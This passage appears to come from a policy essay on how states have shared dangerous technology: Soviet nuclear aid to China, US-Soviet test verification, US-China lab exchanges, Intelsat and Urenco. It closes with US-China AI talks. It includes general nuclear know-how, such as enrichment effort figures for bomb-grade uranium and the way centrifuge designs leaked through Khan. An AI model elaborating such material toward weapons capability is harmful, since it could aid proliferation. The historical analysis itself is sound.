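The Soviet Union could stop deliveries and recall its people, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned. By September 1960, only nine of the 30 nuclear industrial projects it had promised were complete, and another nine had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. China needed only one route to a bomb, so the unfinished projects mattered less than their number suggests.

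| Part of the programme | State when Soviet help ended |
|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Working since 1958 |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Basically complete |
| Plutonium production reactor | Foundations only |
| Plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel | Still undecided |
| Sample bomb and blueprints | Never sent, but Soviet designers had lectured on the 1951 bomb |
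| Short-range missiles | Samples delivered and crews trained |

China therefore concentrated on a uranium bomb. On 5 November 1960, less than eleven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left, it successfully launched its first short-range ballistic missile.

The Soviets had shared in stages, much as Kydd recommends, moving from a research reactor to training and then to weapons. They could stop after any stage, but they couldn't take back what they had already shared. Unlike the solution to a cipher, a bomb design from 1951 still works years later, and a trained physicist can improve on it.

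Withholding the sample also left Moscow without leverage over China. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, later called the decision a blunder for that reason and because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb. In July 1960 Mao told colleagues that if Khrushchev had given China advanced technology, "it would have been a difficult debt to repay."

China was also exposed, because Soviet engineers had helped choose the sites of its nuclear plants and Moscow knew where they were. In May 1965 Zhou told Chinese officers to prepare for the United States, possibly joined by the Soviet Union, to attack those plants. In 1969 China and its former Soviet ally fought on their border.

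### How much time the help saved

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than ten years after Mao's government approved the programme. Estimates of the Soviet contribution differ widely, and national pride affects many of them. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have saved China at least 15 years. Two weeks before the test, Khrushchev told a Japanese politician that the Chinese could do it because the Soviet Union had taught them how. China's authorised history calls the aid inadequate and credits Chinese self-reliance.

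*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* supports the Chinese account. It relies on the historians Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. But that finding concerns what China could do with the plants and people it had by then, and it owed many of them to Soviet help. The essay also argues that the Soviets never handed over the initial reactor designs they had promised. The authorised Chinese history, as Ichikawa quotes it, however, describes Chinese engineers examining a first-stage design that the Soviet side was responsible for.

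Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the withdrawal of Soviet help slowed the programme but did not stop it. This is the most convincing view, though they do not estimate how many years Soviet help saved. In June 1959 the Soviet leaders believed that China was at least two years from producing bomb material. If they were right, China could not have tested a bomb before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help, so losing that help delayed the test by a little over three years at most. In July 1959 Zhou planned on eight years to build a bomb without the Soviets, and China did it in just over five.

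## Nuclear laboratories: rivals who worked together before they trusted each other

In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, although their governments had been enemies for four decades. Some of the same people later worked together to protect Russia's nuclear material from theft, and the Americans tried to build a similar programme with China.

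### The dispute over measuring tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. A 1976 treaty set the same limit for nuclear explosions with peaceful purposes, such as changing the course of a river. By 1987 the US Senate had approved neither treaty. The Reagan administration argued that it could not tell from a distance whether a Soviet test had stayed under the limit.

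The usual method was to record the waves that an explosion sends through the ground. Their magnitude m rises with the yield Y, in kilotons, roughly as

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here b is about 0.75, while a depends on the local rock. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Central Asia, so applying Nevada's value of a to Soviet tests would overestimate their yields. If a is wrong by 0.3, a 150-kiloton explosion looks like one of about 375 kilotons. American officials thought seismic estimates could be off by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been between 75 and 300.

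The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers drill a second hole a few yards from the bomb's shaft and lower a cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface send electrical pulses down it to track how fast it shortens. A bigger bomb crushes it faster. They expected this method to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3, which would narrow the range for a reading of 150 kilotons to between 115 and 195.

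The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements, objecting that a foreign crew working so close to a bomb could spy on it. It also wanted a complete ban on testing. It had stopped its own tests from August 1985 to February 1987 and urged the United States to do the same, but Reagan refused. Seismographs can help to police a complete ban, but CORRTEX can't, because a government that is testing in secret won't let foreigners drill a hole beside its bomb. However accurate it was, the American method therefore suited a government that meant to go on testing.

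In December 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and his American counterpart, George Shultz, agreed to try both methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. If a method proved accurate, the treaties would allow it. The compromise also helped the seismologists, who could use an explosion of known size at Semipalatinsk to find the correct value of a.

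### The Joint Verification Experiment

Preparations took most of a year. In January 1988 delegations toured each other's test sites, and over the following months the US Air Force flew heavy equipment from Nevada to Semipalatinsk. *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, a photographic record from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, shows a 110,000-pound drill rig chosen for the CORRTEX hole, 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment and an 11-ton container of recording instruments. Soviet scientists brought their own seismic recorders to Nevada. By July, the Americans had 34 technicians at Semipalatinsk, and six Soviet scientists had been at the Nevada site during three other American tests while preparing for the joint experiment (Los Angeles Times, *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*).

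The Americans exploded a bomb code-named Kearsarge on 17 August, and the Soviets exploded theirs on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured each explosion.

The hosts limited what their visitors could learn. Each country supplied its own bomb, so it could choose the design it was least worried about revealing. In January the Americans had staged a scene for the Soviet delegation in Nevada, with workmen bundling cable as if for a test. The CORRTEX cable was a more serious problem, because a cable a few yards from an exploding bomb can pick up a burst of electromagnetic energy that can reveal something about how the bomb works. A list of the American records of the experiment, held by the National Archives, includes an anti-intrusion device and a memorandum on intrusiveness. Such devices block the unwanted signal and let through the pulses needed to measure the shock wave. This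 technical answer to the transparency-security trade-off worked because the inspectors needed only one number.

On the day of the Soviet explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use" (Reagan Library (1988)). Nobody could have properly analysed the second explosion by then, so the statement is better evidence of what the Americans wanted than of what they had found. But the negotiators later agreed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and both countries ratified the two treaties in 1990.

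The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, weeks before the treaties took effect, so American crews never monitored a Soviet test under their rules. The United States stopped testing in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996, though the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

The experiment required very little trust at the start. Each side exposed itself about equally, for one explosion, and could have sent the visitors home if they misbehaved. In the terms used earlier, S was not much worse than P. Moscow had also dropped its objection to CORRTEX before the scientists had done any work together, so their later opinions of each other cannot explain why the experiment took place.

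### Protecting Russia's nuclear material

Several people from the experiment were in useful positions when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Evgeny Avrorin was scientific director of one of Russia's two weapons laboratories. Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. In CNS's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Avrorin calls the experiments "key to all of our future collaborations", and Mikhailov says their main result was the chance to talk to American physicists.

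Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. The two countries' scientists began with joint research, including work on fusion driven by explosives, and then moved on to guarding nuclear material. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the secret police, and the Russian state could no longer pay its scientists reliably. Anyone who stole a few kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium would have endangered both countries. American money paid for fences, alarms, detectors at the gates, and accounting systems that could show whether any material was missing.

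The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the results.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Weapons-usable material in Russia needing better protection, outside warheads | about 603 metric tons |
| Material covered by new systems, early 2001 | about 192 metric tons |
| Buildings counted as secured, end of 2006 | 175 |
| Warhead sites due for upgrades by the end of 2008 | 97 |
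| American spending to the end of September 2006, including some in other countries | about $2.2 billion |

These figures somewhat overstate the programme's progress. The auditors noted that the Department of Energy counted a building as secured after quick, partial improvements, even if it planned more work there. Russia also refused the Americans access to two sites that held many tons of material. Russian officials trusted the Americans enough to let them install alarms in many places, but not enough to let them into every plant where Russia worked on warheads.

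The work ended in stages. The agreement that had covered most American assistance expired in 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one. By then Russia could pay for its own security and disliked being treated as a country that needed help. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended many nuclear contacts, and that December Russia told the Americans it would not continue most of the joint security work at its sites. In October 2016 it suspended a separate agreement on nuclear research. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits more than two decades of joint work with helping to create modern security systems in Russia. The Americans can no longer check whether those systems protect the material, though they presumably still do.

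### Chinese visitors at Los Alamos

American contacts with Chinese weapons scientists began earlier, around the time the two countries established full diplomatic relations in 1979. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, July 2026). Hecker took part in many of the events he describes and wanted the cooperation to succeed. He also ran Los Alamos during part of the period when critics accused it of losing secrets to China.

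Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made most of the introductions. He and an American who later worked at Los Alamos had met as young researchers in Copenhagen in the 1960s. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little.

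In 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Two years later five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew three of the five Americans worked in intelligence and let them in anyway. In 1994 the Chinese asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused.

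China was being more open than the United States, though it had far fewer weapons and a weaker programme. Hecker thinks its scientists wanted to see how the American laboratories worked, and gave up less than they gained by letting foreigners visit. Their openness had limits. In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang, in south-west China, the home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. That week, without telling the visitors, the academy exploded a bomb at Lop Nur to test ideas for a new generation of warheads.

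Hecker proposed a programme like the one with Russia, starting with scientific research and including the safety of nuclear weapons. His group believed that Chinese warheads might not be designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive went off by accident. Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, supported him. But officials worried about Chinese spying and about Chinese help to Pakistan's weapons programmes. They restricted the work to a few subjects, mainly controlling nuclear material and preventing its spread, and a committee from six parts of the government supervised it.

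The restrictions limited American exposure, but they excluded most of what the Chinese academy wanted. Hu Side, who headed the academy from 1994, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The laboratories still held five major workshops in the programme's first two years. In June 1998 they spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and record-keeping into one system.

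### The Cox report

That year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 the committee began investigating the nuclear laboratories too. Three years earlier, a Chinese informant had given the CIA a set of papers showing that China held classified information on several American warheads, including the W88, which submarines carry. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. In March 1999, while the committee's report was still secret, *The New York Times* reported that a scientist at Los Alamos was under suspicion.

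The government fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement and then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker calls Lee's breaches of security "egregious".

In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence on behalf of the head of American intelligence. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its later work by showing which approaches to pursue. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. It also recommended that the government assess the value of scientific contacts before ending them. The panel had less at stake than Hecker or Cox, so it is the best guide to what happened. Its findings support Cox on the theft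 but do not show that the secrets got out through the exchange programme.

Both governments pulled back. American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact, and China ended all dealings with the American laboratories for several years.

Hecker maintains that Chinese scientists sought to learn how American laboratories recruit and train people and test computer models against experiments, rather than the details of warheads, because knowledge of how to run a laboratory stays useful for longer. He uses this to argue that China succeeded mainly through its own efforts, and he is probably right. But classification rules cannot hide how a laboratory works from people who spend a year in it. By Hecker's own account, the Chinese academy rebuilt itself along American lines and now competes with American laboratories in most of the technology for maintaining weapons without testing them.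 A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that ordinary scientific exchanges gave away more than Cox supposed, an argument Hecker does not fully follow up.

### A letter nobody would sign

By late 2003 relations between the governments had improved greatly, and the attacks of September 2001 had given both reason to worry about nuclear terrorism. Hu Side and Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, both wanted the two countries' laboratories to resume working together. Brooks wrote to General Qian Shaojun, the officer in charge of China's programme, but Qian wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

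Brooks could get his colleagues to agree that the programme had been legal, but after the Cox report they would not put in writing that it had been beneficial. Qian would not drop the condition, because the report had also hurt the Chinese scientists. Chinese newspapers had repeated the accusations, and even friends and relatives of the men who built the country's bombs had come to believe that those men relied on stolen secrets. The Obama administration did not send such a letter either, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

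Civilian organisations did much better. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security for 7 million curies of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker had moved to Stanford University by then. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a series of unofficial workshops on terrorism and related dangers that Stanford held at its Beijing centre from 2014. Chinese weapons scientists could attend because Stanford was not a government laboratory.

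Hecker found signs in Russian publications that China's weapons laboratories also worked with Russia's, beginning in 1992 and still continuing in 2020. They seem to have concentrated on the science of weapons, which the Americans would not discuss. This weakened the American position, since withholding that knowledge from China could protect it only if no other country shared it.

### Ding on simple and complex safety devices

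In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why nuclear states sometimes help rivals make their weapons safer and sometimes refuse, even when both would benefit. He focuses on technology that prevents accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. A leading example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. A state has an obvious interest in its enemy having such locks. Most earlier research explained nuclear assistance by the supplier's motives, but Ding argues that the supplier also needs a way to pass on the technology without giving away too much else.

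Ding's explanation depends on how complicated the device is. Engineers can copy a simple device from a general description, so the supplier only has to publish the idea. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. Passing that on takes long and detailed contact between the two countries' weapons scientists. They have to discuss how the device fits into a warhead, which may reveal how the warhead works or how to disable it. Ding concludes that governments will allow this contact only if the scientists have already built trust.

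He tests the argument on four American decisions, using archives and interviews with people who were involved.

| Partner | Period | Technology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Early, simple locks | Shared by describing them |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared through close contact between laboratories |

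In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the new American locks in a public speech, hoping that Moscow would adopt something similar. This required no trust in the Soviet government, since a lock on a Soviet missile could hardly be used against the United States. With Pakistan, the suspicion was mutual. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons, and without close technical contact they could not rule this out.

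Four cases can't settle the matter, particularly since the one success with a simple device came in the 1960s and the three more complex cases came after the Cold War. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to trust. Russia had inherited the experience of 715 Soviet nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 American tests and about 45 Chinese ones, so its scientists had less to learn from American warheads than China's did. Russia's nuclear complex was also in a financial crisis, which gave the Americans a stronger motive to cooperate. Trust may have made the work with Russia possible, but the lower risk of revealing useful secrets and the greater need for cooperation could also explain it.

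Hecker's account gives some further support to Ding's view that a description is not always enough. When Agnew visited Lop Nur in 1982, the Chinese asked him to help them get permissive action links. They evidently knew what the locks did, because Americans had been discussing them in public for twenty years, but they still wanted help. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker's group suspected that Russia had supplied the locks instead.

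The American-Chinese work on nuclear material fits Ding's argument less well. A modern system of detectors, alarms and accounts is complicated, and people learn to run it through training and practice. Chinese specialists spent extended periods training at American laboratories, and this cooperation resumed in 2005 even though trust between the weapons laboratories had not recovered. It could resume because a detector at the gate of a civilian institute reveals almost nothing about a warhead. The Joint Verification Experiment also fits the argument less well. It put American drilling crews beside a Soviet bomb, about as close as technical contact gets, before the two sides had any record of working together.

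So close contact seems to require trust only when it exposes something valuable. Ding's distinction is still useful, because sharing complex devices inside a warhead nearly always exposes something valuable. But complexity is only a rough guide, and a government deciding whether to share a safety technology should ask how much its engineers would have to reveal about the weapon. Rival states will face the same question if they try to share safety methods for AI.

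### Whether the work created the trust

The people who took part are sure that working together built trust. Avrorin recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who said he had imagined Soviet people quite differently and could no longer see how the two countries could start a war. Such memories are probably sincere, but they come from scientists who enjoyed the work and were celebrating its anniversary. Nobody measured what the two sides thought of each other beforehand.

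They also describe trust between scientists rather than between governments, and the timing suggests that the governments changed their minds first. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The foreign ministers agreed on the experiment the same month Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. CNS, which is sympathetic to the scientists, calls the experiment a product of the thaw. In China, too, the visits multiplied only after the governments decided to restore relations.

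Politics also ended the work after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even though the American and Russian scientists had known each other for more than twenty years and had become friends.

The ties did make some difference. In 1992 the Americans could start work in Russia's secret laboratories within months of the Soviet collapse, partly because the men in charge had already met in Nevada and Geneva. The programme then survived the Kosovo war of 1999 and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, although both badly damaged relations between the governments. The Chinese programme, only a few years old, collapsed as soon as the Cox report appeared. Longer acquaintance may have made the Russian programme more durable, much as it helped the wartime codebreakers through their quarrels. But Washington also had more reason to keep working in Russia, where it feared that nuclear material might go missing.

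Neither explanation easily accounts for the failed revival with China. By 2004 relations had thawed and the governments were on good terms, and the scientists on both sides had some trust in each other and wanted to start again. The accusations of theft that ended the earlier work stopped them. A partnership that collapses this way can leave the two sides less able to cooperate than if they had never begun, because each then needs the other to admit something before it will return.

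In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met for two days at the training centre outside Beijing. Official work between the two countries on nuclear security had stopped by then, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped run the meeting.

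## Intelsat and Urenco: shared ownership with the technology protected

Intelsat ran the first worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television, and Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Both began as joint projects between governments, under treaties that settled who owned the equipment, who could vote and who could see how it worked. The two cases show how much such rules can reduce the need for trust.

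### Why the United States wanted partners in space

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. In early 1964 no other country had launched a communications satellite, and American officials thought the Europeans were many years from a competing system. American aims, set out in a paper printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, included getting a system working quickly, showing American leadership, serving poorer countries and having one global network instead of several rival ones.

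Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the politics behind these aims. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success in a field where the Americans led. A network that reached newly independent countries would also help the United States compete with Soviet influence there. Officials expected that if the government did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the President, to build the network with foreign partners.

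American officials knew their advantage would not last. The 1964 paper noted that their bargaining power might be at its peak while they had "a monopoly of the boosters", or rockets. COMSAT tried to negotiate with European governments one at a time, but the governments replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". They also disliked a Pentagon plan to put military circuits on the same satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system, and the American military ended up with a separate system.

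### Votes in proportion to money

Governments began signing Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964. Each member's quota, based on forecasts of its international telephone traffic, set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas. The United States had 61%, fifteen European members had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

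| Decision | Votes required | Could the Americans pass it without any European votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of votes cast | Yes, alone, if enough other members attended |
| Fourteen major matters, including budgets, large contracts and charges | The American votes plus 12.5 | No, they needed at least 4 from Europe |
| Some of those matters, after 60 days without agreement on the first global network | The American votes plus 8.5 | Yes, with Canada, Australia and Japan |

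Intelsat's members could not pass any important decision over American opposition. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion, so the American share, originally 61%, could not fall below about 50.6% (0.83 × 61). In practice, according to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The Europeans accepted American control partly because they had no rocket of their own to launch a rival network. The agreement was also temporary. Members had to report on a permanent arrangement by January 1969, and any member could leave at three months' notice if it paid what it owed. A government that doubted American intentions therefore risked some money and a few years of dependence.

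### Satellites shared, rockets withheld

Intelsat's members got telephone and television links, a return on their investment and a chance to bid for contracts. They also got technical information, because companies working for Intelsat normally had to disclose the inventions and data that came out of the work. Members could use these without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the rule did not cover rockets. Technical data also could not give a country's engineers experience of building satellites, and most of the contracts went to American companies.

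The Americans withheld rocket technology because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also be made to carry a warhead. Intelsat's partners helped pay for each launch and used the satellite afterwards without learning how to put one into orbit.

The United States also tried to stop its partners from using American help to build competing networks. Under a policy circulated by Rostow (1967), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, officials could refuse to supply satellites, rockets, detailed drawings or manufacturing methods for such networks, and they did not have to accept a foreign government's assurances about its plans. The policy exempted ground equipment and the data that Intelsat owed its members. A partner that misused the data would still need a rocket, so the Americans could share the data without much trust in their partners.

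These safeguards might have made it safe to admit the Soviet Union too. The Americans had proposed talks in 1963, and the Soviets agreed in February 1964. But Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended waiting until June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". At the talks in Geneva, Soviet delegates objected to an American majority based on telephone traffic. According to Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the most influence at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up its own network, Intersputnik, which remained small.

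Intelsat's members did not have to be American allies. Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Soviet bloc, joined in February 1970 with a quota of 0.10%, according to COMSAT (1970). It had too few votes to have much influence over Intelsat, and it had little money at risk.

### The Americans give up their majority

The United States could have tried to keep its majority by dragging out the talks, because the interim agreement would stay in force until a permanent one replaced it. But the other members could leave, and France and West Germany were already planning their own satellite, Symphonie. In the Office of Telecommunications Management's memorandum *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House official argued that the Americans still had one way to protect Intelsat, since "no nation can establish a regional system without launch services". The memorandum recommended refusing to launch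 satellites that conflicted with Intelsat's aims, and warned that a softer policy would make it easier for the Soviet Union to attract countries to Intersputnik.

Negotiations on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became its basis. Governments opened the agreement for signature in August 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973 (United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981)). It capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT over several years, and let members set up regional networks after consulting Intelsat.

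The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, which is good evidence that rules can restrain even the strongest partner. But it had expected to lose its majority, and it still controlled the rockets. The Americans and Europeans soon disagreed about what would happen if a proposed regional network failed to win two-thirds of the votes in Intelsat's assembly. The Americans had linked their help with launches to the result, so the Europeans could not be sure of getting a rocket. In July 1973 European governments agreed to develop their own rocket, Ariane. American launch policy was one of several reasons, which also included the hope of building up European industry.

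Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001. It is only a partial test of whether states can share a decisive technology, because the United States kept the most dangerous part, the rocket, out of the project.

### Why enrichment is dual-use

Urenco's partners shared a technology much closer to nuclear weapons. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Pipes carry the enriched gas to the next centrifuge, which repeats the process. Power stations typically use uranium with about 4% uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90%.

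The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making a kilogram of bomb material from natural uranium takes about 193 units. Enriching the uranium to 4% takes about 143 units, nearly three-quarters of the total. Urenco's founders first planned a capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, or 350,000 units. If its operators rearranged the machines, that capacity would be enough to make about 1.8 tonnes of bomb material a year.

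### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Until then, enrichment had been mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to the Laka Foundation's *URENCO 1970‒2020*. The three governments expected Europe to build many nuclear power stations and wanted a European supply of fuel. Each country had already made progress with centrifuges. Britain was also trying to join the European Community, and the treaty's preamble linked the project to European integration.

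West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, but a purely German enrichment plant could still have alarmed its neighbours. In a joint project, the Germans could develop the technology while the British and Dutch watched what they did with it. The three governments did not state this purpose, but the terms in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) would have served it well. No partner could use centrifuges commercially outside the project, and each had to offer any new commercial research to the joint companies first. The Germans and Dutch could also watch Britain's commercial work, but not its weapons programme, which the treaty did not cover.

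Urenco's partners had the right to equal shares in the joint companies. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, had to agree unanimously before the companies could build a major plant, export centrifuges or license the technology abroad, so any partner could block the spread of the technology outside the three countries. The Americans could insist on most of the votes in Intelsat because only they had the satellites and rockets, but none of Urenco's founders had a comparable lead.

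All three governments promised not to help any country without nuclear weapons acquire them, expressly including West Germany and the Netherlands. To check this, the treaty relied on inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, on British accounting for nuclear material, and on any inspections the partners were obliged to accept from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The partners could also visit each other to confirm that these checks worked. An enrichment plant suits this kind of verification because inspectors can measure the uranium going in and coming out without learning how the centrifuges work.

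The governments paid just as much attention to secrecy. They signed the *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (Dutch government, 1970) on the same day as the treaty, so that they could exchange secret designs before the treaty took effect in July 1971. Under the treaty, they had to meet common minimum standards for protecting classified material, could not lower the classification of each other's documents, and could admit foreign visitors to restricted areas only if the visitors' own governments had cleared them. But each government enforced the rules on its own territory. If a secret leaked, the country where it happened had sole responsibility for investigating and prosecuting. The others could supply evidence and had to be told the outcome.

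Urenco's three founders were all NATO members, and the Dutch and West Germans had worked together in the European Community since 1958. But the German occupation of the Netherlands had ended only 25 years before they signed the treaty. Intelsat's founders also included three of the Americans' wartime enemies, West Germany, Italy and Japan. States evidently don't need generations of friendship before they start a joint project. Whether they need an alliance is less clear, because the core members of both projects were already American allies or friendly neutrals.

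### How Khan took the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory and contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco. His employer let him visit the plant at Almelo without clearance. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister.

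Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with knowledge of the designs and of the companies that supplied the parts. He led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of a fault in the summons. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow his activities. If so, the CIA also misjudged the danger. In September 1979, after the leak became public, Urenco's Joint Committee asked its security working group to study revisions, according to *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). The timing suggests that the leak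 was one reason for the request.

The Dutch government did not want Pakistan to have centrifuges, just as Britain had not wanted Klaus Fuchs to spy for the Soviet Union. But the German documents were only as safe as the Dutch contractor that handled them. Suppose, with invented figures, that two partners each have a 95% chance of keeping a design secret for ten years, and a third has a 70% chance. The chance that all three keep it is about 63%. Making the first two partners perfect would raise that only to 70%, while bringing the third up to 95% would raise it to 86%. A government thinking of joining such a project should therefore examine most closely the partner with the worst security, including that partner's contractors.

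### Black boxes for France and the United States

Urenco's later partners received centrifuges but not the designs. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005, the French nuclear company Areva could use Urenco's process for purposes other than making weapons. The text published by the UK government also mentions a joint venture between Urenco and Areva to develop centrifuges. The venture supplied a new French plant with sealed machines, so its operators did not need to know how to make them.

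Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico on similar terms in 2010. The following February, the United States, France and the three founding governments agreed on rules for centrifuge plants in America, set out in the *Treaty of Paris (2011)* (Laka Foundation copy).

Fewer people see the designs, so fewer can do what Khan did. But neither arrangement was a severe test, because France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and their own ways of enriching uranium. A sealed centrifuge in a country without either would carry much more risk.

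### Seizure and exit

Hiding the design does not stop a government from seizing a plant on its territory. Urenco's European plants are at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England and Gronau in Germany, and each host government could send in soldiers. Inspectors would probably report the seizure, but they could not stop it. The partners could ask for arbitration, unless one of them objected on security grounds. A government that seized a plant could keep running the centrifuges until they wore out, even if it could not build new ones. Intelsat's partners had less to gain from seizing a ground station, because it was useless without the satellites, which COMSAT managed.

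Leaving is also harder to regulate in Urenco than in Intelsat. A departing Intelsat member lost its share of the network and had to pay what it owed. After the first ten years, a Urenco partner can leave with a year's notice. It remains bound by its promises about secrecy, safeguards and nuclear weapons until the partners agree on replacements. But its engineers would still know how to build a centrifuge, just as Chinese engineers kept what Soviet specialists had taught them, and the other partners would have to rely on those promises and on inspections. None of the three partners has left, and Britain remained in Urenco even after it withdrew from Euratom in 2020.

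## Advanced AI: do the conditions for a joint project hold in 2026?

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and neither government has proposed building one with the other. So far they have agreed to talk about the risks, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Some researchers have proposed much closer cooperation, from a joint project among American allies to a halt that the two governments would enforce together.

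### The American-Chinese talks, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and notes that it produced no major agreement. That November, at a summit in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by promising this, since neither was planning to leave that decision to a computer, and the promise included no way to verify that either side was keeping it.

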